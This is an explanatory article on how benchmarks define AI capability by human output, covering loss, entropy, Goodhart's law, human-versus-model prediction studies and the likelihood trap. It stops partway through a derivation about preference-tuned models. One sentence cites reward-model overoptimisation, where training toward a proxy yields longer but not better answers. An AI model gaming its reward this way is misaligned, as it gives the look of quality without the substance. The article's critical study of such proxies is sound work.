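# Measuring AI capability against human output: how the choice of proxy makes a benchmark unreachable or trivial

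## What does it mean to define an AI capability by human output?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks, a rule for scoring the results and, often, a score that counts as success. Researchers have long used people as the standard in such tests. Depending on the test, a program passes if a judge takes its writing for a person's, if its answers match an expert's, or if it finishes work that would take a professional a day. Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have made another kind of test possible, because they learn by predicting human text and researchers can measure exactly how well they predict it.

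All of these tests try to measure a capability, which is something a system can do, such as translating a contract or finding the fault in a program. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so a benchmark scores a proxy, a quantity that people can measure and hope rises and falls with the capability. A claim like "this system translates as well as a person" also needs a threshold, the value of the proxy at which the claim counts as true. Either the proxy or the threshold can be wrong on its own. A proxy may rank systems in the right order while the threshold is too high for any system to reach, and if the proxy measures the wrong thing, changing the threshold won't fix it.

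### Why people are the yardstick

Part of the reason is how researchers state their aims. *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), reviewed nine accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Most of the nine refer to people. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar definition.

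Defining a capability by human output is also practical. For a few tasks, such as sorting a list, success can be defined without referring to people, but nobody has such a definition for a good essay or a helpful answer. People do write good essays, so their work shows that the task is possible and provides examples to compare against. For writing tasks, at least, these examples are plentiful.

Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to concern capabilities, not processes, so that a system need not think as people do to qualify. Human output fits this principle imperfectly, because what people write partly reflects how they came to write it, including their habits, slips and tastes. A system could do the task well while sharing none of these, just as a chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves that human players choose. It therefore matters whether a benchmark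 requires a system to match or exceed the quality of human output, or to resemble that output.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by *blue*, *green* or *clear* but not by *refrigerator*. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, one reads off the probability the model gave each token based on the text before it.

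The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three words, as a set of course slides also titled *N-gram Language Models* (2026) lays it out:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

The upright bar means "given". This product is the likelihood of the text under the model. If a model gives the three factors the (invented) values 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the likelihood is 0.0001. The n-gram models of the title use only the previous few words to predict the next one, whereas current models can use very long texts, but the multiplication is the same. Likelihood depends on both the model and the text, so "the likelihood of human text" means little without specifying which model and whose text.

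Likelihoods shrink as texts get longer, so researchers take logarithms and average them. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of a real text, and a lower loss is better. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For "the cat sat", the negative logarithms add up to 13.3 bits, or about 4.4 bits per token.

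Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 2 to the power 4.43, or about 21.5, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 21 or 22 tokens. In *FNLP lecture 6*, slides for a course at Edinburgh, Lascarides gives the example of a loss of 6 bits, which is a perplexity of 64. She also asks whether a loss of 5.2 is good. We can't tell, because some text is easier to predict than other text, so a low loss may be due to an easy text or a good model. We can only compare models on the same text.

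### Entropy, and the part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would not know which word a person is about to choose. The entropy of human text is the loss that such a perfect model would still have. Write P for the probabilities with which people choose the next word w, and Q for the model's probabilities. Then, summing over all the words in the vocabulary:

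- entropy: H(P) = −Σ P(w) log P(w)
- cross-entropy loss: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(w) log Q(w)
- KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) says how far the model's distribution lies from the human one. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio in the last line into two terms gives the identity on which much of the later argument rests:

loss = entropy + KL divergence

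The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. So the entropy is a floor under the loss.

Suppose that only three words can follow the phrase about Walden Pond, and that people write *blue* half the time and *green* and *clear* a quarter of the time each. The entropy is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Three models score as follows.

| Model | blue | green | clear | Loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Perplexity |
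|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.500 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.585 | 0.085 | 3.00 |
| Skewed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.750 | 0.250 | 3.36 |

The uniform model contains no information about ponds beyond the list of three words, yet its score is only 0.085 bits short of perfect. The skewed model assigns the highest probability to the wrong word and does worse.

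The toy example gives P, so its entropy can be computed, but nobody knows P for human writing. Researchers can measure the loss, which is the sum of the two terms, but they have to estimate how much of it is entropy. The entropy is also a floor on the loss only on average, over fresh text from the same source. A model that has memorised a passage may assign it a probability close to one, which puts its loss on that passage far below the entropy.

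### Five ways in which human output enters a benchmark

(a) One definition is how well the model predicts human text. The model assigns probabilities to text that people wrote, and the score is the loss or the perplexity.

(b) Another measure is how probable the model's output is as human text. Here the model supplies the text, and the probabilities should come from the human source. Nobody has a formula for those probabilities, so a second language model usually has to estimate them.

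(c) Some tests measure whether a judge, either a person or another program, can tell machine output from human output. They descend from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a person questions an unseen partner and decides whether it is human. Machine output is indistinguishable from human output only relative to a stated judge and a stated amount of text.

An AI capability can be defined by whether the system's output matches a human answer key. The key may hold exam answers, a reference translation or a set of tests that a programmer wrote. If the key contains mistakes, the best score a fully capable system can get without reproducing them is below 100%.

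(e) A capability can be defined by how the system compares with people's work, time or success rate on the same tasks. This needs a human baseline, which is a measured result for a stated group of people.

(a) and (b) are easy to confuse because both involve the probability of text, but they can give opposite results. A program that always writes *blue*, with probability one, is as bad as possible at predicting human text, because its loss becomes infinite the first time a person writes *green*. But under the human probabilities, each word the program writes has a loss of 1 bit, while the words people write average 1.5 bits, so by (b) the program looks more human than people do.

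With (e), the difficulty is more often deciding which people to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues point to this ambiguity in the older definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. In their own scheme, a "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and an "Expert" one at least at the 90th. Only adults who have the relevant skill count, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If they had sampled all adults, the same system could have earned the same label more easily on any task that most people cannot do.

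### Unreachable and trivially saturated targets

A target is unreachable if even a system with the full capability would miss it, or would need unlimited resources to meet it. For example, if a cook had to reproduce a grandmother's soup to the gram, but she never weighed her ingredients and the soup varied each time, the grandmother would fail the test too. A target is trivially saturated if a system without the capability can meet it. For example, a swimming test in a pool shallow enough to walk across will pass people who cannot swim.

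The same proxy can be unreachable or trivial, depending on the threshold. If a system must have a loss below 1.4 bits to count as having a human command of pond adjectives, no system can qualify on average, because even the perfect model scores 1.5. If the threshold is 1.6, the uniform model passes. Only a threshold between 1.5 and 1.585 bits would admit the perfect model and exclude the uniform one, and one would have to know the entropy already to set it there.

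High scores alone don't indicate the second failure. Benchmark researchers also use "saturation" for the point at which leading systems all score near the maximum, and systems sometimes reach it because they have the capability. The test can then no longer distinguish between them, but its result is correct.

### Goodhart's law

Much of the worry about proxies goes back to an episode in British monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how the amount of money people held depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. Similar relationships were failing in other developed countries, and Goodhart noticed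 that the failure was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In 1975 he half-jokingly stated this as a law, that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The wording most people know comes from studies of auditing. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, rendered Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on the auditing of British universities, wrote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version omits Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it stronger than the original. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove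 that whether optimising a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on how often the measure is badly wrong.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing favourable noise, as happens to a basketball team that drafts players on height alone (the example is from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
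- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, like winds so strong that they exceed the design limits of the gauge and it reads too low.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on one of its causes, in a way that breaks its link to the goal, so that a model trained to give longer answers need not give better ones even if good answers have tended to be long, a case that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes.
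- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy, as in the story (perhaps only a story) of the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly developers train, tune or select AI systems to score well on the proxy. In a report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma and colleagues list it as one of the reasons benchmarks stop being useful, along with contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into training data. They say leading benchmarks often stay useful for less than two years.

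### Wrong from the start, or broken by optimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The soup test and the shallow pool never had that relationship. They are bad tests on the first day, even with candidates who have never heard of them, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain why they fail.

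Hospital waiting times are an example of the other kind. The time patients wait in an emergency department is some indication of how well the hospital is running, as long as nobody's job depends on the figure. Then the British government set a four-hour target. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the social-research foundation ISRF, reports that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found hospitals drafting in extra staff for the measurement period and cancelling operations elsewhere. Managers kept patients queuing in ambulances until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission, and they turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways. The recorded waiting times improved, but they no longer showed how well the hospitals were running.

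In principle, the two kinds of failure can be distinguished by applying the proxy to systems that nobody trained or chose with it in mind. If the proxy is inaccurate for those systems, it was wrong from the start. If it is accurate for them and fails only for systems that developers have pushed towards high scores, optimisation made it unreliable. New questions, or a test set that developers never see, can help with the second problem but can't fix a threshold that lies below the entropy of the text.

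Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible and use Goodhart's law to discount high benchmark scores. Whatever one makes of their conclusion about AGI, they are right that a benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the capability it was meant to detect. But this correlation is not quite enough. In the Walden Pond example, the loss tracks the model's quality perfectly, yet a threshold of 1.4 bits is still useless.

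Some cases don't fit neatly into either kind. In the regressional variant, the proxy is noisy from the start, but the noise does little harm until someone selects the top scorers. A proxy can also be wrong from the start without anyone noticing for years. For example, an answer key with errors in one item out of twenty ranks weak systems well enough, but once systems get nearly everything right, the same key marks the best of them down for correct answers. This may look like Goodhart's law even if no developer ever trained on the test.

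## Why do small language models predict text better than people do?

A model's loss is easier to interpret when compared with a person's. If a model predicts web text as accurately as people do, it has reached human level in at least one sense. Small models passed this threshold years ago, even though people wrote the text being predicted. At the time, those models still wrote far less coherently than people did.

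### A guessing game for people and models

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). They built a website that showed a random web text one token at a time. At each step the player guessed the next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the following token. Sixty people took part for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and the others were members of a Facebook group. The score was top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the first choice was right.

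The players averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 56% on the same data with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million, beat every player. A few hours of practice made little difference. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. An earlier study of a podcast transcript, which Shlegeris and colleagues cite, had a similar result, with 50 people together scoring 28% and GPT-2 scoring 36%.

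Predicting tokens puts people at a disadvantage, because they think in words and the players had never studied how GPT-2 splits text. The researchers left out the 6.3% of questions whose answer a player could not have typed, such as line breaks. They also repeated the comparison using only tokens that are whole words, which make up 62% of the data, and the gap shrank considerably. It is unclear how much of that is due to tokenisation, because keeping only whole words also removes many rare names, and models have learned far more of those than people have.

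### Getting a probability out of a person

Top-1 accuracy depends only on the top guess, whereas the loss depends on the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. Nobody can write down probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a second experiment used a simpler task. Players read up to 120 tokens and then saw two candidates for the next one, one from the original text and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. In a practice round, for example, a news item broke off at "The marketing director for the", and the candidates were "Prairie" and "Hay". Players then chose one of eleven probabilities between 1% and 99% that a given candidate was from the original text. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons.

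The odds are enough to recover a probability. Write y for the token that really came next, h(x) for the person's probability of any token x, and r(x) for the ratio h(x) / h(y). The probabilities of all the tokens add up to one, so the ratios add up to 1 / h(y), and therefore:

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x)

If the next word in the earlier phrase about Walden Pond was *green*, someone with the right probabilities would say that *blue* was twice as likely as *green* and that *clear* was just as likely as *green*. Adding these ratios, 2 and 1, to the 1 for *green* itself gives 4, so *green* gets its correct probability of 1/4.

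A sum over the whole vocabulary would still need some 50,000 questions per prompt. The researchers reduced this to about ten with importance sampling, a way of estimating a large sum from a few well-chosen terms. GPT-2 small proposed the comparison tokens, mostly likely ones, and each ratio was worth more the less often the model proposed that token: the researchers divided r(x) by g(x), the model's probability for x. If the model gave each pond word a probability of one third, the terms would be 6 for *blue* and 3 for each of the others, and their average is again 4. To reduce the scatter further, they estimated the person's probability relative to the model's. The loss then follows:

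human loss = loss of GPT-2 small + average of log [g(y) / h(y)]

A player who knows that a model supplied the other candidate can use this as a clue. For example, someone who believed that GPT-2 small wrote exactly like the internet should answer 50% every time, whatever they thought of the two words. To cancel this clue, the researchers multiplied the reward in each round by the model's probability for the correct token. The player's best strategy is then to report how likely they think x is relative to y, h(x) / [h(x) + h(y)].

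By this estimate, people had higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap, because the method has errors in both directions. With so few draws per prompt, the sum tends to miss rare but large terms, which makes any predictor look better than it is. In a check on a model with 14 million parameters, using about 40 draws per prompt underestimated its loss by up to 0.5 bits, which is much smaller than the gap between people and models.

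Other problems make people look worse. The method is very sensitive to calibration, meaning whether the things a person calls 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. Some players found the scoring hard to understand. The most extreme button meant odds of 99 to 1, even if a player thought one token was ten thousand times more likely than the other. When Shlegeris and colleagues rounded the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose significantly but human perplexity hardly changed, which suggests that the finer differences between players' answers carried little information. All the calculations also assume that everyone has the same probabilities for a given prompt. The second experiment therefore measures people's skill at stating odds as much as their skill at prediction. The first experiment also found a gap between people and models, without asking players for odds.

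"Human level" here also means novice level, because nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens the way chess players train at chess. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B (1.3 billion parameters), but even the best would very probably lose to substantially larger models.

### Older measurements with guesses and bets

Claude Shannon described the guessing game in 1951 in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He wanted to estimate the entropy of English and used people in place of a perfect predictor, since anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics. In one version, the subject guessed each letter or space until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. One subject got 79 of 102 symbols at the first attempt and another 8 at the second. That first-attempt accuracy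 is far above 29%, but letters are much easier to guess than tokens. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible.

Shannon turned these counts into an entropy with a thought experiment. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the text from a list of how many guesses each letter took. The list therefore contains all the information in the text, which isn't much, since most of the entries are 1. Shannon estimated roughly one bit per letter for a reader who knows up to 100 preceding letters. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

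The number of guesses a subject needs to find the next symbol doesn't show how confident they were, so Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. The player divides their capital among the 27 symbols and receives 27 times the amount bet on the symbol that comes next. The entropy estimate is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, minus the average growth per symbol in the base-2 logarithm of the capital (slides by Debowski, 2018). A player who always bets evenly keeps the same capital, so the estimate stays at 4.75 bits. A whole committee's bets gave an estimate of 1.25 bits per character, so the capital grew about elevenfold per symbol on average. The text came from the same biography of Thomas Jefferson that Shannon had used.

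The relevant number for the threshold is 1.25 bits, which measures how well human bettors predicted the text. Their loss, like a model's, is the entropy plus a KL divergence for their misjudgements, so it is only an upper bound on the entropy. Shannon's 0.6 bits are a lower bound for an ideal predictor, and people need not come close to it.

### Where the figure of 12 comes from

*Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017) gives a much more impressive figure for human perplexity, 12 per word, but the people in its experiment rated sentences instead of predicting words. Given the first eight words of each of 400 sentences from English newspapers, 24 language models completed the sentences by always choosing the most probable next word. On a crowdsourcing site, 288 people rated the completions and the original sentences from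 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). The "human judgement score" was the number of threes divided by the number of zeros.

The original sentences scored 7.95. The best model, an LSTM neural network, scored 3.51 and had a perplexity of 33.6. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores and the logarithm of perplexity, then extended it to a score of 7.95, where the perplexity was 12. They concluded that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research.

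The curve fits the models well, but the estimate of 12 lies outside their range. Their perplexities ran from 303 down to 33.6, and on a logarithmic scale the distance from 33.6 to 12 is almost half as long as that range. The scores also scatter most where the extrapolation begins. A model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while one with 45.3 scored 2.39. Shen and colleagues call their study preliminary and point out that 12 agrees with Shannon. It does agree with his lower bound, but people who placed bets did much worse. The table converts the figures at 5.5 characters per word, as Shen and colleagues did. The conversion is rough because the texts differ and Shannon's alphabet had no punctuation.

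| Figure | Bits per character | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from guesses, 1951 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Extrapolation from ratings, 2017 | 0.65 | 12 |
| Best model in the ratings study, 2017 | 0.92 | 33.6 |
| Committee of bettors, 1978 | 1.25 | 117 |
| Upper bound from guesses, 1951 | 1.3 | 142 |

A perplexity of 12 is what a model would supposedly need before raters accepted its sentences as readily as those of journalists. Even if the extrapolation were sound, 12 would not be a human perplexity, because it comes from testing whether judges can tell model sentences from human ones, not from testing how well people predict text.

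In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro compared a human perplexity of 12 with GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to its source and rejected it, mainly because it relied on extrapolation. The two values also come from different collections of text, which they consider a minor problem. With 12 as the threshold, GPT-3 had not yet reached human level, even though in the guessing game it was right almost twice as often as people, and a model 1,400 times smaller had already passed them.

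### Why a good predictor can be a poor writer

People write more coherently than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to cover all the plausible ones. A journalist could finish the sentence about the marketing director with any suitable employer, but a predictor has to spread its probability, in the right proportions, over every organisation that might employ one. Having read a large part of the internet and remembering how often each name occurs helps with prediction but does little for the quality of an article. The same news item also has the words "Buy Photo" on both sides of its picture caption. A model can lower its loss by learning such patterns in newspaper websites, but this doesn't make its prose any better.

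The loss also gives every token the same weight. Consider a hypothetical story of 1,000 tokens, only ten of which require remembering the plot. On each of those ten, a weak model's loss is 5 bits higher than a human reader's, for a total of 50 bits. On each of the other 990, its loss is half a bit lower because it estimates word frequencies better, for a total of 495 bits. Overall, the model's loss is about 0.45 bits per token lower than the human's, even though any story it wrote would soon contradict its own plot.

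Predicting the next token as well as a person was therefore a trivially easy target, at least as a measure of writing ability. Goodhart's law has little to do with this, because nobody had tuned GPT-Neo-125M to beat people at next-token prediction, and the threshold would have been too low from the start. Whether lower loss brings more capability is a separate question.

### When prediction is harder than writing

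The opposite mistake is to treat human ability as the most that prediction could require. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the author it predicts. He was replying to the claim, sometimes made, that a model which learns from human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it.

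His clearest example is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the password it came from. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is quick, but for a good function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text. Whoever wrote the page chose each password, ran the function and pasted in the result. An imitator can do the same with a new password, and the new line will look just as genuine. But a predictor reads the hash first and has to say which password comes next, so it would have to break the function.

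Suppose a web page lists a 256-bit hash and then the password that produced it, which has an entropy of 100 bits. The password determines the hash, so the entropy of the pair is only 100 bits. A predictor that can't break the hash function can't predict either one, so its loss will be about 356 bits. If the page listed the password first, a predictor that could compute hashes would have a loss of only 100 bits. The entropy is therefore a floor that only a predictor with unlimited computing power could be sure of reaching. A system might be able to do everything the author of the page did and still have a loss 256 bits above that floor. A threshold set at the entropy of web text is thus unreachable even for a system that writes as well as any person.

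More ordinary text has the same property to some degree. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers, which report observations that the researchers could not have worked out in advance. He also mentions human error, because people make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular mistake requires knowing the person very well.

Yudkowsky's further claim that GPTs are trained on a task "harder than being an actual human" drew the most criticism. Jan Kulveit replied that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and argued that, without limits on resources, this task is about as hard as predicting the internet. People and models both have limited resources, and neither would sensibly use them to predict someone's random slips, which he compared to lottery numbers. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter called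 the comparison a type error because two tasks can be compared only at stated levels of performance. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that human ability is a ceiling for GPTs. Kulveit had already accepted that it is not, and the hash example establishes this.

The example doesn't show how capable any actual model is. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this with a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move beforehand, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken the encryption, and it would be silly to call it brilliant just because perfect play is so hard. Christiano thought GPT-4's loss on its own task was probably much easier to achieve than human-level performance on the human task.

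Another commenter, titotal, doubted that prediction was an efficient way to become good at something. titotal argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to predict how people play, and would lose badly to a chess engine built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the details, so if game records named the winner first, a good enough predictor given the heading of a game that White wins would produce superhuman moves for White. titotal conceded that this might one day be enough to beat the best human, but still expected the engine to be far stronger for the same amount of computation.

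In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter followed the AI researcher Yann LeCun in arguing that even a model that predicts text far better than people do may be unable to write at length. Every earlier token comes from a person when the model predicts, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own mistakes. If it writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when she is still on the board, the text that follows will build on that error and move further from anything a person would write. Others replied that a model can also correct its mistakes, as people do. The argument helps to explain how GPT-2 could beat people at prediction and still write badly, but it doesn't show that better models must fail in the same way.

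## Why is the most probable text not the most human or the best?

A model can predict human text well and still write badly. Proxy (b) therefore scores the system's writing directly, using a model trained on human text to estimate how probable it is. Higher probability indicates more human writing only up to a point. It helps distinguish grammatical sentences from gibberish, because people write grammatical sentences far more often, but the most probable text of all is usually one that people would almost never write, for reasons that are partly unrelated to language.

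### A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because changing any head to a tail makes the sequence nine times less probable. Its probability is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. If we tossed the coin 100 times every day, we would see that sequence about once a century.

A typical result has about ten tails. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and one of them comes up 13% of the time. The table gives the negative base-2 logarithm of a single sequence's probability, in bits.

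| Tails in 100 tosses | Cost of one such sequence (bits) | Number of such sequences | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 10 | 46.9 | 17 trillion | 13.2% |
| 15 | 62.7 | 253 quadrillion | 3.3% |

The entropy of 100 tosses is also 46.9 bits. About 94% of results have between five and fifteen tails, so most results have an information content fairly near the entropy, while all heads has only a third as much. In information theory, the "typical set" contains the sequences whose average information content per symbol is close to the entropy per symbol. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Locally Typical Sampling* with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For long sequences, the typical set contains nearly all of the probability, yet it often leaves out the most probable sequence.

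A benchmark for imitating the 90% coin could score each sequence by its probability. A machine that prints "heads" 100 times would then get the best possible score, and the coin itself would do worse on all but 3 in 100,000 attempts. Better probability estimates wouldn't help, because they are already exact in this example.

### Loops and empty pages

There are too many possible texts to score them all, so finding a highly probable one takes a search. Beam search, the usual method, keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by a token, and again keeps only the most probable. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, ran it with 32 partial texts on GPT-2 Large, using a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as the prompt. The continuation began plausibly, with a study in a scientific journal, then reached the name of a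 Mexican university and repeated it over and over.

For the vast majority of phrases Holtzman and colleagues tried, even random ones, each repetition in such a loop made the next more probable. When they widened the search to 64 or more partial texts, it returned no text, because the most probable continuation was to stop at once. *Locally Typical Sampling* cites machine translation experiments by Stahlberg and Byrne in which the most probable translation of a sentence was usually the empty string. Likelihood favours short texts because each added token lowers it. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes this advantage, but then loops score very well, since each repetition is more probable than the one before.

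The coin example explains only part of GPT-2's repetition. All heads is the most probable sequence even when the coin's probabilities are correct, but people hardly ever write a university's name ten times in a row, so GPT-2 probably assigns the loop far too high a probability. Training on human text gives a model few chances to correct such an estimate. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A better model might stop producing loops, but its most probable text could still be as unrepresentative as 100 heads.

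Sampling without any search had the opposite problem. When Holtzman and colleagues drew every token from GPT-2's full distribution, the text was less probable than human text and soon became incoherent. They blamed the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together are drawn too often. If these tokens have a combined 1% chance at each step, a 200-token passage will contain two on average, and the model has to continue from each of them. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. They argued that a good method should produce text with a perplexity close to that of human text, rather than as low as possible.

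### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured where human ratings of text stop rising with its probability. They chose 100 continuations with a wide range of likelihoods under the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline they named the likelihood trap. For a continuation of 30 tokens, the length they used in their main experiment, −58 is about 1.9 nats per token, or a perplexity of roughly 7 (assuming natural logarithms).

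One of their prompts is a complaint about a company that has changed its phone menu to push customers towards email. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 is a jumble of names and broken email addresses. At −86, the text is a reasonable complaint. At −23, it includes a "link to a phone number here" and then repeats the prompt word for word.

Less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability lay beyond the turning point, so almost all random samples came from the range in which more probable text was, on average, better. Likelihood is therefore a fair proxy for quality as long as nobody selects for it. A search for the most probable text does select for it, and so finds the rare text beyond the turning point, where quality tends to fall as probability rises.

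Staying below the turning point wasn't enough to make likelihood a good target. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favoured probable continuations but discarded any beyond −58. It still did poorly against methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time. The researchers did not investigate what causes the trap. The exact position of the turning point is also uncertain because they used only 100 continuations.

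### Is good text close to the entropy?

If very probable text is dull and very improbable text is garbled, the best text may contain about as much information as human text does on average. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, call this the expected-information hypothesis. They measure a text's information by its negative log-probability and predict that text that seems human falls within a small interval around the entropy, which is the average for human text. They reason that people write to communicate, and that a text with much more information than usual is hard to process, while one with much less conveys little.

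To test this, they had a GPT-2 model write stories and another model, BART, summarise news articles, using several methods of choosing tokens. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 texts. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random samples of the model's writing. In the story task, both the human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to contain far less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than the rest. In the coin example, one standard deviation is three tails, or 9.5 bits, and 100 heads is more than three standard deviations from the entropy.

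These results, which Meister and colleagues call preliminary, don't fit perfectly with the likelihood trap. A model's entropy is the average negative log-probability of its own random samples. In the crowdworker study, over 99.5% of such samples were less probable than the turning point, so the ratings peaked at texts well above the model's usual probability. Perhaps GPT-2's random samples are less coherent than human text, which would make the model's entropy too high to approximate the entropy of human text. The peak could then be near the human value but far from the model's.

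Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives only a weak necessary condition for good text. Someone could combine a loop and a string of nonsense in the right proportions and match the average information per word of human prose. *Locally Typical Sampling* guards against this with a method that favours, at every step, words whose information is close to the model's expected value. The method reduced repetition to about the human level, but a system can follow it and still write things that are false or pointless. Holtzman and colleagues had also found that they could easily match the perplexity of human text by adjusting the share of probability from which nucleus sampling draws. "As probable as human text" therefore excludes loops and gibberish, but it is also a trivially saturated benchmark, since GPT-2 can meet it.

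### Models tuned on human preferences

Current chatbots are not plain models of human text. After the first stage of training, developers usually tune them on human preferences. In the common method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, asked what this does to the relation between probability and quality. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives a text y the probability p₊(y), where

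log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Here p(y) is the probability under the original model, r(y) is the reward, β sets how close the tuned model stays to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

As with the coin, the average of log p₊ over a large collection of texts drawn from the tuned model is almost certain to be close to a constant, the negative of that model's entropy. The averages of log p and r/β must therefore add up to roughly a constant. If the average log p is 5 nats lower in one typical collection than in another, the average r/β must be about 5 higher.

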